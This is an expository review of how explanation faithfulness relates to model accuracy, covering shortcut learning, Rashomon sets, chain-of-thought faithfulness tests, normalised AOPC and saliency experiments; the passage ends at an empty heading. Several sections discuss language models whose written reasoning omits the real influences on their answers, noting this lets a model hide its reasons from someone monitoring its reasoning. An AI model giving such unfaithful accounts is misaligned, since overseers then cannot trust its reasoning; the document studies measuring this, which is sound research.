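Having only the accuracy score creates a different problem, because a model can score well by using a clue that happens to be in the test data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The husky classifier from the first section was deliberately trained to use such a shortcut, but a well-documented case from 2019 arose by accident.

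Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The other was a neural network first trained on a much larger collection. At finding horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the neural network 81.60% in average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall). The difference is not statistically significant.

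The researchers explained both models with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the parts that produced it, working backwards until every pixel has a share. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector heatmaps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

The researchers then edited the images to test whether the heatmaps were faithful. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The tag had been in the benchmark for almost a decade without anyone noticing its effect.

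The overall scores hinted at the problem, since the Fisher vector classifier averaged 60% across all categories and the neural network 72%. But the more accurate network also used a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. It scored 88% on aeroplanes, its second-best category. Nobody noticed the padding while looking through heatmaps for all 20 categories. The researchers found it only when they grouped similar heatmaps automatically.

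Those classifiers are outdated, but language models can also give correct answers with deficient justifications, as in the earlier example of Llama-3.1-8B. Its derivation left out the hint, whereas the heatmaps were faithful and so exposed the copyright tag.

One good defense of separate scoring is that shortcuts are failures of prediction, which a better test would reveal. If the benchmark had included horses without tags and cars with them, the Fisher vector classifier's score would have fallen. But someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag before building that test, and in this case the suspicion came from an explanation.

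The other answer is that combining accuracy with faithfulness would not have caught the problem. Suppose the Fisher vector classifier correctly labels a photograph with a copyright tag as a horse, and the heatmap highlights the tag. The prediction is right and the explanation is faithful, so a gated score based on faithfulness gives full credit. The content of the explanation reveals the shortcut, because a copyright tag is no reason to call something a horse.

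Detecting shortcuts therefore requires a measure of whether the reasons are acceptable, which is closer to reference agreement than to faithfulness. Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated such a measure on a benchmark where annotators had drawn a box around every object. They divided the average relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average inside it, so a high ratio means that the classifier relied heavily on the background. The Fisher vector classifier had a high ratio for boats, which it recognised mainly by the water below them, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

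This measure works only if the heatmaps are faithful, because otherwise it reflects the explainer's behavior instead of the classifier's. It also depends on the annotators' view of what counts as a reason. For example, water is decent evidence for a boat in most photographs, even though it is outside the annotated box.

An evaluator can detect a problem by comparing accuracy and agreement side by side, provided that both are measured on the same images. A four-way table allows this comparison and shows which photographs are worth examining. A joint score would fall if the classifier relied on tags, but it would fall in the same way if the classifier looked at horses and misidentified them.

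### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The last problem arises even when a model is accurate and its explanation is faithful. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from a tax return, and the two figures always match. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the outcome equal income, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Three models predict the outcome perfectly.

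| Model | Error | Rise in squared error if form income is shuffled | Rise if tax income is shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses form income only** | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| **Averages the two** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Uses tax income only** | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Shuffling gives each applicant another applicant's figure, and the squared difference between two independent values with variance 1 averages 2.0. In the middle model the shuffled figure has half the weight, so the squared error is a quarter as large. The explanation "The model relied on the income you put on the form" is faithful to the first model and false for the third, yet no test of their predictions on the lender's files could distinguish these two models.

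A Rashomon set is a collection of models that all predict nearly as well as the best one. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance across the set, which they call model class reliance.

1. Choose a class of models and how much worse than the best a model's error may be.
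2. Find the model within that limit that relies least on the feature.
3. Find the one that relies most on it.

If the class consists of every weighted average of the two income figures, reliance on form income ranges from 0 to 2.0. The zero shows that a model can be accurate without using the feature. A minimum well above zero would show that every accurate model in the class relies on it, and we would learn more about the problem from this than from any single model. Choosing a wider class or a looser limit in the first step can widen this range but cannot narrow it.

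Exact duplicates are rare, but correlated features are common. Chen and colleagues point out that lasso, a method that sets many of a linear model's weights to zero, tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others. A faithful explanation of a lasso model could therefore omit a gene that matters. Elastic net, a related method, spreads the weight across the group. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) still lists this dependence on the chosen model as a limitation of permutation importance.

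Retraining the same algorithm on resampled data shows only part of the problem, the training variance in the formula above. Molnar and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the quality of 1,599 wines from 11 chemical measurements. In a single random forest, alcohol and sulphates looked almost equally important. When the importance scores were averaged over 15 retrained forests, alcohol was clearly more important, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap. But the partial dependence curve for alcohol became less certain, especially for very weak and very strong wines.

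Error bars on such averages are hard to get right because the resampled training sets share examples. In simulations, 95% intervals for partial dependence contained the algorithm's average curve only 33% to 59% of the time. A standard correction for the overlap raised this to between 80% and 98%. Retraining also covers only the models that one algorithm tends to produce, so it can miss other accurate models in the Rashomon set.

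A defender of separate scoring would say that none of this is a fault in the explanation. The lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant, and US lending rules require it to state the factors it actually considered. The factors another lender's model would have used are irrelevant. Molnar and colleagues likewise say that intervals for a single fixed model are appropriate in an audit. This defense is sound as long as the model stays fixed. But an applicant who spends two years acting on the stated reason may reapply and be scored by a retrained model that relies on something else. The defense also doesn't help a scientist, who isn't interested in the particular model.

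Joint scoring helps neither of them, because all three income models are perfectly accurate and each could have a perfectly faithful explanation, so every joint score would be at its maximum. Separate scores for accuracy and faithfulness would be just as uninformative. Accuracy still determines which models to compare, but the scores also need to show how much the explanation changes from one of those models to the next. For the lender's first model, that means reporting the range of 0 to 2.0 next to the single figure of 2.0.

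## Do faithfulness tests partly measure accuracy?

Faithfulness and accuracy are separate ideas, but a test of one can also measure the other. Many faithfulness tests remove part of an explanation and check whether the model's answer changes. A model that can reach the answer without the missing part will keep its answer, so doing the task well lowers its faithfulness score. When people label reasoning by hand, accuracy can instead raise the score, because they call reasoning unfaithful more often when the answer is wrong. In both cases, an apparent difference in faithfulness between two models may be a difference in accuracy.

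### The same-answer test

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but it may have settled on the answer before it started writing. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, called this post-hoc reasoning and tested for it in two main ways. They cut a chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately, and they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not using the rest of the text.

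These tests need many runs per question, so the researchers compared models of different sizes using the same-answer test, which needs only two. The model answers each question once with a chain of thought and once without.

- Unfaithfulness = questions with the same answer both times / all questions

Accuracy affects this score because a multiple-choice question has only one right option, so a model that is right both with and without reasoning gives the same answer both times. If it answers a share *a* of the questions correctly without reasoning and a share *b* with reasoning, its answers must match on a share of at least *a* + *b* − 1.

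The table applies this minimum to the accuracy of Lanham and colleagues' main model. The last column is their score for cutting the reasoning short. A higher score means the cuts changed the answer more often, which suggests more faithful reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Fewest possible matches | Score when cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0% | 0.44 |
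| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0% | 0.26 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 22% | 0.11 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 39% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 37% | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 66% | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 78% | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 92% | 0.02 |

On the easiest task, the model's two answers have to match at least 92% of the time, no matter how it produced its reasoning. The score in the last column falls almost steadily as accuracy without reasoning rises. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its written steps when it can't do the task without them. They also found less faithful reasoning on easier versions of an addition task.

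They do not equate post-hoc reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 15 internally by adding 12 × 10 and 12 × 5, then writes out those steps. It would also answer 180 without writing the steps, so it fails the same-answer test, even though the steps describe what it did.

When they compared model sizes, a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training) scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. They concluded that a model has to be capable enough to produce faithful reasoning on a task, but not too capable. If so, it would be difficult to get both accurate answers and faithful reasoning from one model.

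### Unfaithfulness scores that follow accuracy

Those models all belonged to one company's unreleased family. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the same-answer test on the same eight benchmarks with 15 openly available models: three Llama 2 models (7 to 70 billion parameters), six FLAN models (77 million to 20 billion) and six Pythia models (70 million to 2.8 billion).

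The larger Llama 2 models scored as more unfaithful, in line with the earlier finding. Some of the smallest models also had very high unfaithfulness scores, but for a different reason. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of the algebra questions because it chose the same letter nearly every time, and it got only about a quarter of them right. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original file is always A, its accuracy without reasoning was 100%.

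To correct for this tendency, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and had the model answer each question again without reasoning. They then divided the original score by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter as before.

- N = questions with the same letter before and after shuffling / all questions
- Normalised unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / N

Three hypothetical models show what the division does. Each answers multiple-choice questions with four options, and the correct option is equally likely to be any letter.

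| | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness | N | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always chooses A** | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| **Chooses at random** | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| **Always right** | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |

The model that is always right chooses the correct option wherever it moves, so it gives the same letter in only a quarter of random shuffles. Before the division, it scores the same as the model that always chooses A. After the division, the two ignorant models have equal scores, and the model that is always right scores four times as high.

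The real models showed a similar pattern. Bentham and colleagues plotted accuracy against unfaithfulness, with one point for each model on each benchmark, and calculated R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. R² was 0.025 for the original unfaithfulness score and 0.740 for the normalised one, with more accurate models appearing more unfaithful.

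Dividing by N creates part of this correlation, because N is low for accurate models. An alternative measure in the paper's appendix avoids the division. The researchers shuffled the options between the run with reasoning and the run without it, then counted how often the model chose the same option, regardless of its letter. R² rose to 0.862 with this measure. On ARC Easy, each of these models has a score on this measure within four percentage points of its accuracy.

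| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Unfaithfulness with reshuffled options |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| FLAN-UL2, 20 billion | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 91.1% | 89.2% |

Bentham and colleagues point out that this version is also flawed, because it changes both the order of the options and whether reasoning is included, so a changed answer could come from either.

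They consider the rate of changed answers a defective test of faithfulness and advise against using it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead cites the same work for a conclusion about the models, that more accurate ones tend to be less faithful.

Combining this test with accuracy would produce odd results. Using the original option order, the largest Llama 2 model had an accuracy of 91.8% on ARC Easy science questions and changed its answers on 8.1% of them, compared with 35.4% and 60.6% on algebra. Multiplying accuracy by the share of changed answers would give the model a better joint score on algebra (0.21) than on science (0.07), even though it is much less accurate on algebra.

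### Wrong answers as a detector of unfaithful reasoning

Bentham and colleagues compared averages for whole models and had no independent judgment of whether any particular chain of thought was faithful. FaithCoT-Bench, the annotated benchmark from the first section, provides such judgments. Shen and colleagues had the two annotators label the reasoning independently, discuss doubtful cases and disagreements, then check each other's labels and discard whatever they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 (the measure corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1). But this figure comes after the discussions, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree on a first reading.

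The annotators classed about 42% of the unfaithful cases as post-hoc reasoning and 58% as chains whose steps do not properly connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step. Skipping a step can also make an answer wrong, which is a reason to expect verdicts of unfaithfulness and wrong answers to go together.

Faithfulness tests do partly measure accuracy in the public release that Angdembay and colleagues tallied. The reasoning is unfaithful for 233 of the 514 wrong answers (45%) and for 107 of the 789 correct ones (14%).

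A detector that calls reasoning unfaithful whenever the answer is wrong would flag 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (68.5%) and 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29.2%). Its AUROC is the probability that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more unfaithful than a random faithful one, with ties counted as half.

- The unfaithful chain has a wrong answer and the faithful one a correct answer: 0.685 × 0.708 = 0.485. The detector ranks the pair correctly.
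- Both answers are wrong or both are correct: 0.685 × 0.292 + 0.315 × 0.708 = 0.423. The detector cannot separate the pair, which counts as half.
- The unfaithful chain has the correct answer and the faithful one the wrong answer: 0.315 × 0.292 = 0.092. The detector ranks the pair the wrong way round.

The AUROC is 0.485 + 0.423 / 2, or about 0.70. An auditor would need the true answers to use this detector, and it ignores the reasoning. It is a useful baseline because a test that examines the reasoning should be able to score higher.

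### Splitting the results by correctness

Angdembay and colleagues compared this baseline with several ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning.

- Step removal deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes.
- Prefix instability reveals the reasoning one step at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the options shift.
- Step support uses a second model to count the steps that do not follow from the question and the earlier steps.
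- Premise distance maps which earlier steps each step depends on, and measures how far back they are.
- A language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question, the options and the reasoning, but not the true answer, and rates unfaithfulness from 0 to 100.

They calculated each method's AUROC for all the chains together, then separately for those with correct answers and those with wrong ones. Within each group, the answers are either all correct or all wrong, so a method can't raise its AUROC by detecting which answers are wrong.

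| AUROC for detecting unfaithful reasoning | All | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness alone | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Step support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Premise distance | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.493 |
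| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On the full set, none of the automatic measures does better than simply checking whether the answer is wrong. Among correct answers, three of them have some value, but two are useful only when their scores are reversed, and the third, step support, does little better than counting steps. When the researchers divided the number of unsupported steps by the length of the chain, step support performed at chance.

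Among wrong answers, which account for 69% of the unfaithful reasoning, none of the automatic measures is detectably better than guessing. Their confidence intervals still allow modest effects, up to about 0.60 for reversed step removal.

The judge is the only method that clearly beats the baseline. It still performs much worse on wrong answers than on correct ones, which its score for all chains together doesn't show. Nearly half of the pairs behind that score compare an unfaithful chain with a wrong answer to a faithful chain with a correct one, so a judge can rank many of them correctly by spotting the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini may do this to some extent, even though it was told that correctness was not the question. Its unfaithfulness ratings predict wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684.

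Its performance on wrong answers also depends on the subject. It scored 0.88 on algebra but only 0.60 on TruthfulQA. Within each of the four models, it scored between 0.60 and 0.66 on wrong answers, so the combined figure of 0.679 slightly overstates its performance on any single model.

Shen and colleagues had seen a related problem when they compared two other judges on the benchmark. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and subject, the judge that assessed whether the reasoning as a whole was faithful had a higher F1 than the one that looked for errors in individual steps. An error in a step is therefore an imperfect sign of unfaithfulness, since an explanation can faithfully report a model's mistaken reasoning.

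### Why step removal points the wrong way

The step-removal score is the average, over all steps, of

|P(answer, given all the reasoning) − P(answer, given the reasoning without that step)|

The average scores are almost the opposite of what we would expect if a high score meant that the answer depends on the written steps, and therefore that the reasoning is faithful.

| Average step-removal score | Faithful | Unfaithful |
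|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0.371 | 0.397 |

Faithful reasoning that led to a correct answer has the lowest score of the four. Angdembay and colleagues give an explanation that also applies to the same-answer test. A model that has solved a problem can fill in a deleted step. If someone removes "7 × 6 = 42" from "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, so 17 × 6 = 102", the model can calculate 42 again and stay confident in 102. If the model has built an argument around an answer it could not have reached by itself, the text may be the only support for that answer, and removing a step lowers the model's confidence more.

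Step removal therefore measures how much the answer depends on the text, and on this benchmark that dependence is weakest where people consider the reasoning most faithful. Correct answers also score as less faithful than wrong ones under step removal, whereas annotators label them as more faithful. A detector trained to reproduce step-removal scores would learn scores that conflict with the annotators' labels.

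Angdembay and colleagues checked the result on reasoning that no annotator had labelled. They collected responses in which one of two small models switched from a wrong answer to the right one after being given a hint it didn't mention, as in the hinted derivation in the first section. They compared these with responses to problems the models had solved without a hint, so every answer in both groups was correct. Step removal, used as intended, had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

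This supports the explanation but is less independent than it looks, because the comparison group consists of problems the models had just solved unaided, where one would expect deletions to have little effect. Chance also affects the labels, since Llama solved 59% of the hinted problems when asked again without the hint.

### Limits of the FaithCoT-Bench results

All the figures for annotated reasoning come from one benchmark of 1,303 labelled chains. The automatic measures in the table cover only the 633 chains from the two open models, and only 74 of those are unfaithful chains with correct answers. The labels have also changed. On the counts in Shen and colleagues' paper, a wrong answer alone predicts unfaithfulness with an AUROC of only about 0.64, and wrong answers account for 52% of the unfaithful reasoning instead of 69%. Nobody can repeat the split on the earlier labels, because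 they are no longer public.

The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and this may have influenced their verdicts. Angdembay and colleagues reply that their split gives the same pattern with the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness. But that label is also a human judgement, and it agrees with the four-way label on 95.7% of the chains, so the matching result does little to rule out this bias.

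Evidence from inside the models provides a stronger reply. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning among wrong answers. For Llama, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.67 on reasoning chains not used to train it, while the automatic measures did no better than chance. For Qwen, they found no clear signal. The annotators' distinction therefore corresponds to something inside at least one of the models, though the probe result doesn't identify what that is.

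The models are also old. FaithCoT-Bench uses Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2024 and 2025, and Bentham and colleagues' models are older still. Current models are far more capable, so their detection rates may differ. Their higher accuracy also makes the same-answer test more of a problem, because a model that gets 99% of a benchmark right both with and without reasoning has to give matching answers on at least 98% of it.

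### Feature attributions and the range of possible scores

Perturbation tests for feature attributions have a similar weakness, because the model affects how high even a perfect explanation can score. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. All four features are present, so both models output 1.0, and the weights are the true attributions.

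The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is computed by removing features one after another and averaging how far the output has fallen from its original value after each removal. Removing the most important features first makes AOPC a version of comprehensiveness.

- First model: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75
- Second model: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

Both explanations are exactly right, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer features.

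Backup features have a similar effect. Suppose a model adds 0.7 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and 0.3 if feature 3 or feature 4 is present. Removing only feature 1 changes nothing because feature 2 remains, and no ordering of the features can achieve a comprehensiveness above 0.60. If the model instead needs both features in each pair, the maximum is 0.925. A language model that can answer without its written steps gets a low score for the same reason as the model with backups.

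A model's confidence also limits its score, because removing words can lower a probability of 0.55 by at most 0.55, but can lower a probability of 0.95 by up to 0.95. If a model becomes more confident as it becomes more accurate, its highest possible score can rise without any improvement in the explanations.

Edin and colleagues correct for these differences by finding the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could get for a given model and input.

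- Normalised AOPC = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Possible raw scores range from 0.50 to 0.75 for the first model above and from 0.35 to 0.90 for the second, so a perfect explanation of either model now scores 1. A raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first model and 0.64 for the second.

The researchers tested twelve text classifiers with eight attribution methods on five datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible score averaged around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. They also found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared raw scores across models.

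Normalising often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues measured the change with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between rankings before and after normalising ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 for models, depending on the dataset and score, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods. Raw scores are therefore fairly safe for comparing methods on a single frozen model, but not for comparing models.

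The correction can take a lot of computation. Trying every ordering is feasible only for very short texts, so the researchers used a search that keeps only the most promising orderings at each step. The search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and for one dataset it had to keep 200 times as many orderings at each step as for the others.

Large differences between models remained after normalising. With the best attribution method, one film-review classifier scored 0.75 and another 0.44 on the same texts. Edin and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the second classifier breaks assumptions that attribution methods make, such as that features act independently. If so, its explanations really are less faithful.

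*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for another source of unfairness. Attribution methods spread their scores differently, so a test that removes words in proportion to those scores deletes more information for some methods than for others. The paper adjusts for the expected loss of information, which makes comparisons between methods fairer but does not address the different ranges of different models.

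### Artefact or real link?

The same-answer test could still be valid despite an R² of 0.74. When a task is easy for a model, the model may compute its answer first and then write reasoning that has no effect on it. Accuracy and unfaithfulness would then be correlated because one leads to the other, and the test would be measuring a real property of the models. This is compatible with Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that models rely on written steps when they need them.

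Bentham and colleagues doubt that the correlation reflects a real link. If it did, they argue, very capable models would have to reason differently from people on every task they do well, yet their written reasoning usually looks sensible to people. They think it more likely that capable models have absorbed the information in the steps during training and can use it without writing it down. If so, the written steps could still describe the process accurately.

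The disagreement is partly about what faithfulness requires. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish measuring an agreed target poorly from choosing a different target. The same-answer test is a reasonable measure of whether the model needs its written reasoning. This matters to someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because a model that doesn't need the text can leave its real reasons out. But whether the text describes how the model got its answer is a different target, and the multiplication example shows that a model can fail the test even when its description is perfectly accurate.

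To separate an artefact from a real link, researchers need to vary faithfulness while holding ability constant, or the reverse. Splitting answers by correctness helps, but it holds only the outcome constant, since a correct answer may be a lucky attempt at a hard problem or one the model gets right every time. This probably explains why step removal still gave results in the wrong direction among correct answers. Researchers would get a better comparison by asking the model each question many times without reasoning, grouping the questions by how often it gets them right, and testing the faithfulness score within each group.

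Researchers can also design a test that doesn't directly reward or penalise correct answers. For *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used a language model to help write a plausible but flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems, then placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning. The model passes if the planted argument alters its position and if, from reasoning to answer, it either keeps a consistent position or openly explains any change. Across twelve models, the association between this score and accuracy was weak and statistically insignificant after the researchers controlled for model and task. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) likewise found no consistent relation between accuracy and its own faithfulness scores for reasoning about images.

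Han and colleagues control for the model, which removes overall differences between models, so they answer a narrower question than Bentham and colleagues asked. A model's ability may still affect its result on their test. A capable model can spot the planted flaw, explain it and return to its original answer. It then fails because its position has not changed by the paper's definition, even though its reasoning may describe exactly what happened.

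All these comparisons would be easier if researchers could check a score against cases where they knew how the model had reached its answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure exists without such knowledge, and treats current scores as proxies. Bentham and colleagues propose an experiment, which they leave to future work, to test whether a model uses the information in its written steps. Researchers would find the parameters that store the information in each step, disturb them, and see whether the answer suffers more than when they disturb random parameters. If it does, the model was using that information, even if it could have answered without writing anything. Otherwise, the low faithfulness score was probably correct.

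## Do more accurate models give more faithful explanations?

The evidence doesn't show that more accurate models always give more faithful explanations, so a developer can't infer faithfulness from accuracy alone. Among language models that explain their own answers, faithfulness improves from the smallest models to mid-sized ones, but studies disagree about larger models. In a large experiment on image classifiers, the link between explanation and prediction was weaker in the best networks. Studies disagree partly because researchers use "faithfulness" for different measurements.

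### An experiment on 30,000 image classifiers

The image experiment comes from *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023), which used a public collection of 30,000 trained networks for each of four datasets: CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). The networks all had the same three-layer design and only 4,970 parameters, but differed in training settings such as the learning rate, the starting values of the parameters, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

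The collection's creators had picked these settings at random, so Karimi and colleagues could analyse them like treatments in a drug trial. For a given image, a setting affects both the network's prediction and the heatmap that explains it. The researchers made the heatmaps with four common saliency methods, which score the pixels or regions of an image.

- Gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.
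- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- Grad-CAM uses the network's later layers to highlight whole regions.

To find the effect of one optimiser on one image, they compared networks trained with it to networks trained with other optimisers, averaging over the remaining settings. They measured the distance between two predictions, or two heatmaps, *a* and *b* as

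2 − 2 exp(−γ‖*a* − *b*‖²)

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and approaches 2 as they move apart.

They then correlated the settings' effects on predictions with their effects on heatmaps. The argument is that if heatmaps explain predictions, a setting that changes one a lot should change the other a lot. For comparison, they included a dummy explanation that copies the prediction and therefore has a correlation of 1.

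Karimi and colleagues sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy. For Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation tended to rise with accuracy but fell in the most accurate 1% of networks. The highest correlations were only around 0.5.

### Shuffling the predictions

A training setting can affect a heatmap indirectly, by changing the prediction it explains, or directly, by changing the network's internals. To separate these effects, the researchers shuffled the predictions among the networks and recomputed each network's heatmap for the prediction it received. For example, a network that had predicted "frog" might now get a heatmap for "truck". Shuffling removes the indirect effect but keeps the direct one, so a large drop in correlation means that much of the setting's influence had passed through the prediction.

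As accuracy rose, the drop for real heatmaps fell further short of the drop for the dummy explanation, so more of the variation in the better networks' heatmaps came from something other than the prediction. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence was direct. Karimi and colleagues find this especially worrying because people are likely to deploy the best networks.

But few people would deploy these networks. The top 1% of networks for CIFAR10 were only 50% to 57% accurate. For SVHN, the middle fifth scored between 19.5% and 19.6%, about what a network would get by always answering with the most common digit. On those datasets, the experiment mostly compares mediocre networks with ones that had barely learned anything. It also covers only one network design and one type of explanation, saliency maps, so it provides little evidence about large networks or written explanations.

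The shuffling test may also exaggerate the trend. The best MNIST networks are 97% to 98% accurate, so nearly all of them give the same answer on most images, and shuffling usually replaces a network's answer with an identical one. If the heatmap depends only on the predicted class, it stays the same and the correlation hardly drops, however good the heatmap is. The dummy explanation avoids this problem because it copies the exact probabilities, which still differ between networks. The problem is smaller for CIFAR10, where even the best networks often disagree. Karimi and colleagues describe the test as an approximation to the standard way of separating direct from indirect effects.

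A deeper problem is that this test can penalise faithful heatmaps. Suppose a training setting determines whether a network recognises a horse by its shape or by the copyright tag in the corner of the image. Both versions predict "horse", so the test would count any difference between their heatmaps as a fault, even though faithful heatmaps should differ. The dummy explanation gets a perfect score and reveals nothing about how either version reached its prediction. The experiment does show that heatmaps respond to much besides the prediction, but some of that may be what a faithful explanation should pick up.

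### Larger language models

A heatmap comes from applying a formula to a network from outside, so there is no obvious reason for a better classifier to have better heatmaps. But a language model writes its own explanations, and a more capable model might write better ones.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 language models from 13 families, most with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, checked whether the model's answer changed, and looked for the new word in its explanation. In one example, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model has to judge whether the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B first judged that it could not tell from the text. When the building became a "greyish building", the model switched to "yes" with 94% probability,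 and its explanation never mentioned the colour.

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model could get a perfect hit rate by always repeating the whole question, so the researchers also counted false alarms, mentions of words that made no difference. A correlation between influence and mention takes both into account, but it favours short explanations when influential words are rare. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. At that rate, two hypothetical models would compare as follows:

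| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long explanations** | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Short explanations** | 40% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.65 |

For a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, the AUROC is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2, which doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are. Siegel and colleagues ran each instruction-tuned model under five length settings and calculated one AUROC from all five. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. Every score they tried, including the plain hit rate, also rose with accuracy on the original questions, and the AUROC was the most closely associated with accuracy.

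They caution that their questions were about common sense, where there is often one natural way to reach the answer. A competent model will probably use that method, and a model trained to write plausible explanations will describe it, so the explanation can match the method even if the model can't report on itself. The people who most need faithful explanations worry about models whose real reasons would be unwelcome, and common-sense questions don't test such cases.

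Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found an even steeper trend in ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They asked each model to classify a text, edit it slightly so that its answer would change, and then classify the edited version. Across two tasks, classifying film reviews and identifying the logical relation between two sentences, the share of edits that changed the model's answer had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

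This test probably rewards general ability as well as self-knowledge, since a model that is good at writing and recognising negative reviews will succeed without knowing anything particular about how it works. Another of the paper's results is harder to explain by ability. When the researchers told a model to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits matched human annotators' evidence better but changed its own answer less often, so its explanations were less faithful even though they looked more reasonable.

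### Where the trend stops

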